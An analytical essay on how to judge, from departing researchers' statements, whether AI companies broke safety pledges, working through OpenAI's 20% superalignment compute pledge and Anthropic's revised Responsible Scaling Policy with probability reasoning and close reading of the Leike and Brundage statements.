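# Judging whether an AI company broke a safety pledge from what departing researchers say

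## What departure statements are and what outsiders try to learn from them

A departure statement is a public text or interview in which someone leaving a company explains or comments on the exit. Researchers at AI companies have published a fair number of these since 2024, mostly as posts on X or essays, and many of the writers worked on safety. Outsiders read them to learn what is happening inside companies that disclose little. Often they are looking particularly for signs that the company has broken a pledge, meaning a public promise to do or not do something specific.

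In the best-known case, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and explained why on X. He had co-led the superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in July 2023 to find ways to control AI smarter than humans. He wrote that his long disagreement with the company's leaders over priorities had reached "a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also complained about compute, the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, used to train, run and study AI models. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

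Ten months earlier, OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its compute to this work, and readers connected the complaint to that promise. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib inferred from the resignations that the company had given up on its commitment to safety research. Quartz wrote that OpenAI had reportedly not kept its commitments, but it had more evidence than Leike's posts, because Kahn had by then interviewed other people who knew the team's work.

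They may have been right. But Leike did not write that OpenAI had broken the 20% pledge, and inferring that from what he did write takes several steps, any of which could be mistaken.

### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. These companies employ safety teams that test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to keep present and future models doing what people intend.

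Safety teams can be small. Superalignment had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by that August. Their research also contributed to products. Goldman notes that some of the better methods for stopping today's chatbots from writing malware came from people whose main worry was AGI.

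In December 2023 the superalignment team released a paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Experiments on such a question require researchers to train and run models many times, on graphics processing units (GPUs) that the company could otherwise use to build its next product or serve its customers. A safety team's compute budget therefore limits what it can attempt, and Kahn's sources blamed the shortage of compute for holding back superalignment's more ambitious ideas.

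Kahn also reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects, which executives granted or refused. All of this happened in internal meetings and messages. An outsider can test a released model or read its safety report, but cannot count the chips a particular team had in a particular month, and AI companies do not usually publish such breakdowns. Even the press figures for superalignment come from inside the company. Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources said the team never got close to 20%, and in 2026 the New Yorker, as summarised by Tech Brew, put its share at around 1% or 2%.

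People rely on others' word for much of what they know about history and science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out. A former employee may also have had a view of the company that few outsiders could match. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, had spent three and a half years there, helped draft the company's framework for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

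Even an insider sees only part of a company. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired chief executive Sam Altman and then took him back. Kokotajlo told Goldman that afterwards it felt as if Altman and the company's president had been "consolidating power", but added that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes.

Six departures between 2024 and 2026 produced the statements that matter most here:

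- **April 2024:** Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, quits OpenAI and later tells Vox that he had lost trust in its leadership.
- **May 2024:** Jan Leike, co-head of the superalignment team, leaves OpenAI and criticises its priorities on X.
- **October 2024:** Miles Brundage, senior adviser on AGI readiness, leaves OpenAI and writes that no AI company is ready for AGI.
- **Late 2024:** Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked with Brundage, announces that she is leaving OpenAI.
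- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher on model training, resigns from Anthropic with a warning on X about the whole industry.
- **October 2026:** David Robinson explains in the Atlantic why he quit OpenAI.

Leaving is not in itself an accusation. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the other head of superalignment, left in the same week as Leike and wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Anyone who treats the exits as the evidence has to explain why two heads of one team went out of the door with such different messages. (Kahn's sources offer a partial answer: Sutskever had played no role in directing the team since the previous November.)

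### From a complaint to a broken pledge

A departure statement shows that a company broke a pledge only if four conditions hold. The speaker must have said what readers think they said, must believe it, and must be right about the facts. Those facts must also amount to a breach, meaning that the company failed to do what a stated reading of the pledge required by a stated date.

Trial lawyers have long had a checklist for most of this. Temple Law School's *Hearsay*, written for advocates, describes a triangle that the legal scholar Laurence Tribe drew to show how a second-hand statement can mislead a jury. The words may be ambiguous, which leaves it unclear what the speaker said, or insincere, which hides what the speaker believes. The speaker may also have the facts wrong, having misperceived or misremembered the event. Tribe's triangle does not cover whether those facts amount to a broken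 promise, because that question is not about the witness.

*Did the speaker say it?* Leike wrote that his team was sometimes short of compute, but he gave no percentage. A reader who reports that "Leike said OpenAI broke its 20% promise" misreports him, even if OpenAI did break it. Retelling also introduces errors, most of them harmless. Coxon's resignation post went up on a Monday according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, and on a Tuesday according to the Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The day doesn't matter for judging Anthropic, but retelling can also drop a word like "sometimes", which readers can catch by checking the original post.

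*Does the speaker believe it?* Salib considered whether safety work had become obsolete and the people who ran it were exaggerating the danger to stay relevant. He found this implausible because Leike and Sutskever both had the skills to move to equally prestigious and well-paid work on making AI more capable, and could have done so without leaving OpenAI. This is a decent argument against one motive for exaggerating, but it doesn't rule out others, and a sincere speaker can still be wrong.

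Outsiders try to learn whether the speaker is right about the facts. A claim about the 20% depends on how much compute the team received and how much the whole company had secured by July 2023. The head of a team knows the first figure very well but may know the second only roughly. People who watched the same events can also recall them differently without anyone lying. Five of Kahn's sources said superalignment's trouble getting compute grew worse after the board crisis, but another disagreed, saying the trouble had been there from the start.

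*Do the facts amount to a breach?* Even if Leike meant exactly what his readers thought, believed it and had every number right, the pledge might still have been intact in May 2024. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. If the company meant to deliver most of it late in the pledge period, giving the team little in the first year would not yet have broken the pledge. I expect readers skip this step most often, because the question feels settled once they have decided that the speaker is honest and well informed.

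Salib's article skips it too. He concludes that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people who left were delusional. He allows that people inside the company could reasonably disagree about how risky AGI is, but argues that disbanding the team within a year would still be irresponsible. That may be true, but acting irresponsibly is different from breaking a pledge, and a company can do either without the other.

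The legal philosopher Hylke Jellema offers a practical method for answering the questions about the speaker. Jellema (2022), in *Eyewitness evaluation through inference to the best explanation*, starts with a witness report that a robber wore a red shirt and asks what could have produced it. The witness may have seen the shirt clearly, misremembered its colour under stress, or lied to frame someone, or the person taking notes may have misunderstood. The more plausible the explanations that don't require a red shirt, the less the report is worth. Jellema recommends making each explanation specific so that it can be checked. "Leike's team received its full share and he wanted more" is much easier to test than "Leike was bitter", because if it were true, budget records and colleagues would contradict him.

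Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016), a blog post summarising the work of the evidence scholar David Schum, quotes his maxim that a chain of reasoning "cannot be any stronger than its weakest link" and applies it to witnesses. The chain is usually weaker than its weakest link. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The remaining 34% includes cases where the speaker is confused about the facts but the company did break its pledge, so it is not the chance that the company kept its word.

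### Putting numbers on a statement

The standard way to work out how far a statement should change someone's opinion comes from probability theory and needs two quantities. The prior is the probability that the company broke the pledge, as judged before anyone resigned. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the company broke the pledge than if it kept it. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, use the same ratio for criminal trials, with guilt and innocence in place of breach and compliance. A ratio above 1 favours breach, a ratio below 1 favours compliance, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless because it was equally likely either way.

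Bayes' rule connects the two:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

Suppose a company has pledged to let outside inspectors into its laboratory once a year. An observer at first thinks there is a 20% chance that it broke the pledge last year, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Then an employee resigns and says that managers cancelled the inspectors' spring visit. The observer estimates that the chance of a cancelled spring visit is 90% if the company broke the pledge and 30% if it kept it, since visits get moved for many reasons. If the employee's statement is certainly true, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and the posterior odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. That is more than double the original 20%, but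 a breach is still less likely than not.

Now let the employee be fallible. Schum and Martin insist on keeping testimony about an event apart from the event itself, and the arithmetic shows why. Say the employee would report a cancellation 80% of the time if it happened, and 10% of the time if it did not, through error or spite. Assume too that what the employee says depends only on whether managers cancelled the visit. The ratio becomes

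(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.73 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 2.4

and the probability of breach comes out at about 37% instead of 43%. If the employee would be just as likely to complain whether or not the cancellation happened, the ratio falls to 1 and the observer is back at 20%.

These inputs are guesses, so the second digit of the result is not reliable. Writing them down is still useful because people judge evidence badly when they consider it all at once. When Schum and Martin asked people to weigh a large body of testimony in their heads, some treated contradictory testimony as corroboration or counted the same information twice. People did not make these mistakes when they judged the same evidence in small logical steps.

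In the inspection example, the ratio cannot rise above 3, however honest and well placed the employee is, because cancelled spring visits are fairly common even in years when the company keeps its pledge. A report from the same employee that no inspector came between January and December would be far stronger evidence, since a company that keeps a promise of yearly inspections cannot have a year without one. The observer needs to know what the company promised to recognize that the second report is stronger.

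## Establishing exactly what was promised

A reader checking a pledge should start with the company's original announcement, because the wording changes as people repeat it. Kahn's article on OpenAI's 20% pledge gives three versions of the promise. It is "20% of its computing power" in the headline, 20% of the company's "then-available" resources in the opening paragraph, and different again in the announcement Kahn quotes further down. A fifth of whatever OpenAI owns grows as the company adds chips, while a fifth of what it had in July 2023 is fixed and becomes easier to spare.

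Once readers have the original text, they can ask who made the promise, what quantity it covers, who or what receives it, by when, how anyone would measure it, and who can check. Some of these questions will have no answer in the text. Leaving them open is better than guessing, because the judgment of whether there was a breach may then depend on the guess.

### OpenAI's announcement of July 2023

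OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, a web page dated 5 July 2023. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of making AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. The page lists Leike and Sutskever as its authors, so Leike helped write the promise that many readers later thought he was accusing OpenAI of breaking.

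OpenAI's pledge did not give enough information to calculate how much compute it promised. "Secured to date" fixes the base in July 2023, but OpenAI gave no figure for that base. AI companies order chips well before they arrive, so the compute that OpenAI had "secured" may have been more than it was running. Short paraphrases made the promise less clear. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company had yet to buy. Leike also shortened the pledge, writing in a tweet quoted by AIwire (2023) in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

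OpenAI promised the compute to work on a problem, not to a particular team. It called the superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. In the looser summary at the top of the same page, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", which most people would take to mean the team's work. The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI named no unit of measurement, no schedule of yearly amounts and no outside body that could check its records.

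### Three ways to count 20%

The most important detail missing from the pledge is a schedule. One of Kahn's sources gave three examples of what OpenAI might have meant: 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023. On the 20%-a-year reading, alignment research gets 20 chips for four years, or 80 chip-years (one chip-year is one chip running for one year). On the 5%-a-year reading, it gets 5 chips for four years, or 20 chip-years. If the back-loaded reading also totals 20 chip-years, alignment research gets 1 or 2 chips until July 2026 and then 14 to 17 for the final year. The 20%-a-year reading therefore provides four times as much computing as either of the others.

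All three readings have some support in the announcement. If compute means chips, the plainest reading is that 20% of them are set aside for four years, which also fits the present tense of "we are dedicating". The 5% reading treats the 20% as a total to be spread over the four years.

The back-loaded reading fits the research plan on the same page, even though it sounds like an excuse. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability first, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. A team following that plan might well need most of its chips late. But OpenAI also aimed to solve the core technical problems within the same four years, and a team that waited three years for its chips would have little time left to use them.

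### How growth in OpenAI's compute changes the answer

Press figures for the team's share of compute may use a different base from the pledge. The New Yorker's figure of around 1% or 2%, for example, could be a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time. Multiplying such a share by *k*, OpenAI's total compute at that time divided by its total in July 2023, converts it into the pledge's terms.

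**share of July 2023 compute = share of current compute × k**

A team's compute as a share of OpenAI's July 2023 total is its share of the current total multiplied by how much the total has grown since then. If OpenAI's compute has tripled, a team with 1–2% of the current total has the equivalent of 3–6% of the July 2023 total.

| *k* | Team's use, as a share of July 2023 compute | 20% a year | 5% a year |
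|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2% | missed | missed |
| 2.5 | 2.5–5% | missed | met only if the team had 2% |
| 5 | 5–10% | missed | met |
| 10 | 10–20% | met only if the team had 2% | met |
| 20 | 20–40% | met | met |

Under the 20%-a-year reading, therefore, OpenAI kept its pledge only if its compute had grown at least tenfold, or twentyfold if the team had only 1%. Under the 5%-a-year reading, its compute must have grown 2.5 to 5 times. The back-loaded reading has no column because OpenAI could not break the pledge under that reading before the final year, which runs from July 2026 to July 2027.

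An estimate of *k* has to cover growth between July 2023 and May 2024, the period of about ten months when the superalignment team existed. A figure for 2026 would be far too high. Compute also grows during a year, so judging a yearly allocation requires the average of *k* over that year. OpenAI's announcement gives neither the starting total nor a forecast, so an outsider would have to estimate both totals in the ratio from chip purchases, electricity use or later company statements.

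The 20%-a-year reading, though, can be tested without the missing number. Besides the share of current compute, Kahn's sources all said that the team never received anything close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured *as of July 2023*. The pledge uses the same base, so no growth estimate is needed. If the sources are right, the team's allocation fell well short of 20% a year. Their statement doesn't settle the 5% reading, because a team with 5% or 6% of the July 2023 amount would satisfy that reading and still be nowhere near 20%.

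Even then, a strict reader could point out that OpenAI disbanded the team before the first year was over. If the pledge meant a yearly total, whether the company could still have caught up depends on the percentage it had promised. Suppose alignment research had used 2% of the July 2023 compute for ten months. To average 20% over twelve months, it would have needed 110% of that compute for the last two, more than the company's entire 2023 stock, so the 20% target was practically out of reach by May 2024. To average 5%, it would have needed 20% for two months, which is quite possible.

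Growth in OpenAI's compute also makes the back-loaded version of the pledge easy to keep. If OpenAI now has ten times its July 2023 compute, the 14–17% of the 2023 amount still owed in the final year is only 1.4–1.7% of its present total. Anyone who calls the pledge broken on every reading has to explain why OpenAI could not still deliver that amount by July 2027. However, defending OpenAI on this reading means defending a much smaller promise than the one most people heard in 2023.

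### Whether disbanding the team ended the pledge

Closing the team did not in itself break the pledge as worded, because OpenAI had promised compute to the problem and expected several teams to work on it. Kahn reports that the company reassigned the remaining staff internally. If they continued the same research, the compute they used would still count toward the pledge.

Not all computing power used for safety would count toward the 20%, however. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Chips used to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice therefore wouldn't count. According to Kahn, the approach that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out after Leike's resignation put much more weight on testing models then in development than on theoretical work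 to make future ones safe. A company could devote a lot of computing power to such tests and still miss the 20%.

The two budgets are hard to separate. OpenAI's plan for superalignment included automated searches for problematic behaviour, research into what happens inside models, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them. Researchers can do all of this on today's systems, as the announcement says. An accountant who wanted to reach 20% could probably count a good deal of ordinary safety testing as alignment research, and OpenAI gave outsiders no rule for disputing that.

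In contract law, anticipatory repudiation means making it clear before the due date that one will not perform. Disbanding the team is evidence of repudiation, but it is weaker evidence than an announcement that OpenAI had dropped the 20% commitment. OpenAI was also still displaying a shortened form of the pledge in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*. If the pledge meant 20% a year, the shortfall that Kahn's sources describe would be a breach unless other teams made up the difference. On the other readings, closing the team makes a breach more likely but is not itself a breach.

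### When there is no pledge to test

Miles Brundage said in October 2024 that no AI company is ready for AGI. That may be true and important, but using it to show a breach requires a document in which OpenAI promised to be ready, with some account of what "ready" means and by when.

The 2023 announcement comes fairly close to a promise. OpenAI said its goal was to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years, and a footnote describes success as producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This is a clearer test than anything OpenAI wrote about the compute. But the company called it a goal, said it was "not guaranteed to succeed", and explained that it was aiming at superintelligence because that is a much higher level of capability than AGI. If OpenAI misses the goal in July 2027, its research project will have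 failed, but it won't have broken a promise.

Two other places to look are OpenAI's Charter, its statement of founding principles, and its Preparedness Framework, the policy on dangerous capabilities that Robinson helped to draft. An outsider can't measure a company against a broad aim to make AGI safe, but can check whether it followed a rule against releasing a model with a certain capability without certain safeguards. A company could follow such a rule exactly and still be unready for AGI in Brundage's sense, because readiness also depends on things the rule doesn't cover. Unless someone can point to a more exact promise, "OpenAI is not ready" is only a criticism of the company, because there is no pledge to check it against.

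### The pause that Anthropic promised and then withdrew

Anthropic made a much more detailed pledge and later changed it publicly. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the higher its level and the stricter the safeguards Anthropic needed. The company promised to pause if it became able to build stronger models before it had the safeguards they required.

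| In effect from | Version | Anthropic's wording | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" | If Anthropic cannot comply with the safety procedures for the next level |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | When a model in training is at least as capable as one that requires that standard |
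| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Only for the most capable models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors all have strong safety measures |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | Cases outside those two, with no obligation |

The 2023 version specifies most of what OpenAI left open. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts improvements in training methods) and every three months. A named officer would report any failures to carry out the policy to the board each quarter.

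These terms were exact enough for Anthropic to identify its own breaches. On its policy updates page, it admitted in October 2024 that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic described these breaches as trivial. The same month it revised the terms, lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six, but the earlier evaluations were still late under the old terms.

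Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, went much further. The company moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave as further reasons that tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It added that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

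The old promise already allowed exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. By version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle. They explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors were lax, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will tighten if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

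### Is it bad faith to revise a pledge?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise it and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He writes that people should judge a change on its merits, without presuming that changing a policy is wrong.

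He also argues that the old pledge was harmful. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic into a very costly pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable calls. Still, if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's own safety measurements less trustworthy, and outsiders depend on those measurements to tell whether it has kept the promise.

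Critics reply that Anthropic presented the policy as something firmer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once rebuked a sceptic, saying that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were very clear. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses to the mast. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, but he credits it for saying so openly and in advance. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise.

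Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the lines were and never said they could not move. That accurately describes his words, but it doesn't address the conversations Habryka recalls. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Williams and Freund also fault the company for failing to correct the impression, although on balance they came round to the new policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause.

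One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post made the more basic objection that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. That seems too strong, because a commitment that can only be changed publicly still rules out quietly doing less than promised. Under the 2023 policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting a separate trust, and Anthropic had to publish them before they took effect. Until then, the old terms applied and Anthropic could violate them, as it did with the late evaluations.

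The openness and timing of a revision therefore both matter. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model that reached ASL-3. It dropped that promise in version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025. When it released Claude Opus 4 two months later, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of abandoning the commitment, then added a clarification that a marked-up PDF linked from the policy's web page did discuss the change. This was a revision, but few people would have noticed it. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company said that the relevant threats did not call for such protection. That may be true, but relaxing a requirement just as it falls due gives outsiders more reason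 for suspicion than relaxing it years ahead.

The February 2026 rewrite falls somewhere in between. Anthropic said it was making the change before it reached the higher levels, and none of these critics identifies a model that the company trained in violation of the pause rule while the rule was in force. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written on its updates page that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to document a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement.

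On this evidence, Anthropic revised its written pledge and did not breach it. The complaint that it let people believe in a stronger promise is better founded, but it concerns what staff said and what the company did not correct. OpenAI, by contrast, set no procedure for changing its 20% compute pledge and left a version of it public. If the compute never came, OpenAI failed to keep the pledge and did not say so.

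What a departure statement can show also depends on which version of the pledge was in force at the time of the events it describes. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, more than six months after version 3.0 took effect. Training a dangerous model that summer without adequate safeguards could not have breached the 2023 promise to pause, because Anthropic had already withdrawn that promise. Such training could have breached the narrower promise to delay, but only if Anthropic was clearly ahead of its competitors or all of them had strong safety measures.

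## Separating reports, judgements and predictions in the statement

Most sentences in a departure statement don't directly bear on whether the company kept a particular pledge. People who resign in protest mix what they saw with what they think of it and what they fear will follow. Someone checking for a breach has to separate these, and the simplest way is to mark each sentence as a report, a judgement or a prediction.

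A report describes something the speaker saw, heard or did. A judgement evaluates something by a stated or unstated standard. A prediction is about what will or could happen.

An employee leaving the laboratory that promised to let in outside inspectors once a year might write that managers cancelled the spring visit, that they don't care about safety, and that someone is going to get hurt. The claim about the cancellation is a report, which an outsider could check against a diary. The claim that managers don't care is a judgement, which a diary couldn't settle. The claim that someone will get hurt is a prediction, and it could come true even if the company let the inspectors in every year.

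One way to tell a report from a judgement is to ask whether two people who agreed on every detail of what happened could still disagree about the sentence. If they could, it contains a judgement. Two employees might both know when and why managers cancelled the visit but disagree about whether the managers cared about safety. Many sentences contain both kinds of claim and need splitting. In "They recklessly cancelled the visit", the cancellation is a report and "recklessly" is a judgement.

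Each report then needs two checks: whether the speaker was in a position to know it, and whether it bears on a term of the pledge, such as the amount or the date. Kokotajlo's report that he lost trust in OpenAI's leaders passes the first check but fails the second, because it doesn't show how many chips anyone received. Reports of what other people said need extra care. If a speaker heard colleagues say that a project was short of money, that is good evidence that they said it, but it is good evidence of a shortage only if the colleagues were in a position to know.

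Judgements have some value as evidence. An inspector who calls a building a fire trap may be summing up forty faults that she hasn't listed. But nobody can compare unlisted faults with the terms of a promise, and a researcher who dislikes a company's strategy will probably speak harshly of it whether or not it kept a particular pledge. A harsh judgement is therefore usually weak evidence that the company broke that pledge, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. A reporter can get better evidence by asking what the judgement is based on, since the answer may include reports.

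Predictions are weaker still as evidence of a breach, because a forecast can't show that a company has already missed a deadline. But some statements about the future also contain a report. For example, "My manager told me we will never get those chips" describes an existing plan, and it would be evidence that the company had decided not to keep its promise.

### Leike on compute and "shiny products"

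Jan Leike's thread of May 2024 is short enough to mark up almost completely. These are its most important claims.

| What Leike wrote | Kind of claim | Was he in a position to know? | Does it bear on the 20% pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities" | Report | Yes, he took part | No |
| "Sometimes we were struggling for compute" | Report | Yes, he co-led the team | Yes, but he gives no amount |
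| "it was getting harder and harder to get this crucial research done" | Report, with a judgement in "crucial" | Yes | Only if lack of compute was the cause |
| "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | Judgement | He saw a good deal of it as a team leader | No |
| "Building smarter-than-human machines is an inherently dangerous endeavor" | Judgement | He was an expert on the subject | No |
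| OpenAI's employees can "ship" the cultural change it needs | Prediction | Nobody could know | No |

The thread does not mention the 20% figure, the July 2023 announcement or any promise about compute. Leike had helped write the announcement, so he almost certainly remembered the number. The omission should not count for much, because he may have thought the pledge was intact or may have been careful about what he could lawfully disclose.

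The sentence about struggling for compute is a first-hand report from someone who would have known when his team's experiments had to wait for chips, and it concerns the resource OpenAI had promised. How strongly it suggests a breach depends on how the pledge is read. If his small team had been getting a fifth of all the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a shortage would be a little surprising, though researchers who train large models can use up almost any allowance. On that reading, the report is modest evidence of a breach. If the company was delivering 5% a year, occasional shortages would be less surprising. On the back-loaded reading, shortages would be expected in the first year, so the report is close to worthless as evidence of a breach.

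Leike's remark about "shiny products" is the line most people remember, but it bears much less directly on the pledge. A company could put its products well ahead of safety and still hand over the promised chips, perhaps because it had promised them publicly, or it could take safety very seriously and miss the target because a supplier delivered late. Leike's remark is a reason to worry about OpenAI, but treating it as evidence on the 20% means assuming that the general attitude affected this particular budget, which it may well have.

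### How the press turned a shortage into a broken promise

The earliest coverage did not connect Leike's sentence about compute to the pledge. Goldman and Kahn, writing on the day of the thread, put "shiny products" in their headline and mentioned neither. Other writers picked out the compute sentence and made it stronger. Wccftech, a technology news site, wrote that Leike's team "often struggled" to get the computing resources it needed, directly above a quotation in which Leike says "sometimes".

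The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*, published the same month, mentions the 20% pledge and adds: "Apparently, that promise was not kept." The word "apparently" marks this as the writer's inference, but the sentence appears in the middle of a summary of Leike's thread, so a hurried reader would attribute it to him. The article also says Leike asked for much more "computing bandwidth" to prepare for future models. He wrote only "bandwidth", and he wanted some of it to go to societal impact, so he probably meant people's time and attention. The added word makes a complaint about priorities look like a second complaint about computing power.

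In his article of 22 May 2024, Salib quotes Leike as writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind … struggling for compute". The ellipsis replaces a full stop and the words "Sometimes we were", which makes an occasional problem sound constant. Salib had also just described the 20% pledge. He then cites Leike's thread to support the view that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously, writing that "Leike has said as much."

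Leike had said less than that. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat, which suggests that it had become a lower priority but had not been abandoned. He also ended by telling OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change the culture, which would be odd if he thought the company had given up on safety altogether.

These writers may still be right about the 20%, and Kahn's sources support their conclusion far better than the thread does. But those sources, not Leike, reported the shortfall, so anyone who cites both "Leike's claim that OpenAI broke its promise" and Kahn's article is counting one piece of evidence twice.

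### Brundage on being ready for AGI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI five months later, after more than six years at the company, and published a much longer and calmer text, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He writes that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't either.

Brundage's claim about whether OpenAI was "ready for AGI" is a judgement. He uses the phrase to mean something like readiness to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. Two people who knew every procedure at OpenAI could still disagree about whether those procedures met that standard. Assessing readiness was Brundage's job, and few outsiders were as well placed to do it, so his opinion deserves a lot of weight on how prepared the industry was in late 2024. But it does not show that OpenAI broke a pledge, because OpenAI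 had not promised to be ready by then.

Brundage also qualified the statement in ways that people who quote him tend to leave out. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial. He also said that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready "at the relevant time" was a different question. A student who would fail a June exam if she took it in October may still be on schedule. Brundage wrote that the answer for AGI would depend on things like regulation, the difficulty of the safety problems and how OpenAI's safety culture developed. He thought recent appointments to the board were a step in the right direction. But he wrote that the remaining gaps were large enough that he expected to work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

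Brundage's passage about cutting corners could be mistaken for an accusation, but it is a general argument about incentives. He argues that companies will not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, and that they have a reason to cut corners when they can't verify how careful their rivals are being. He adds that this "is not a comment specifically about OpenAI". The argument would apply even to a company that had kept all its promises.

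The essay contains some reports. Brundage says OpenAI was going to divide his AGI readiness team among other teams, and that he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were. The advice matters more, because it means OpenAI's leaders knew of some shortcomings by October 2024. If the company had publicly claimed to have none, his report would help to show the claim was false. But he doesn't list the gaps, so an outsider can't match them to any rule or commitment.

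He does not allege a broken promise anywhere in the essay. He also asks himself whether people should work at OpenAI, and answers that in many or most cases they should.

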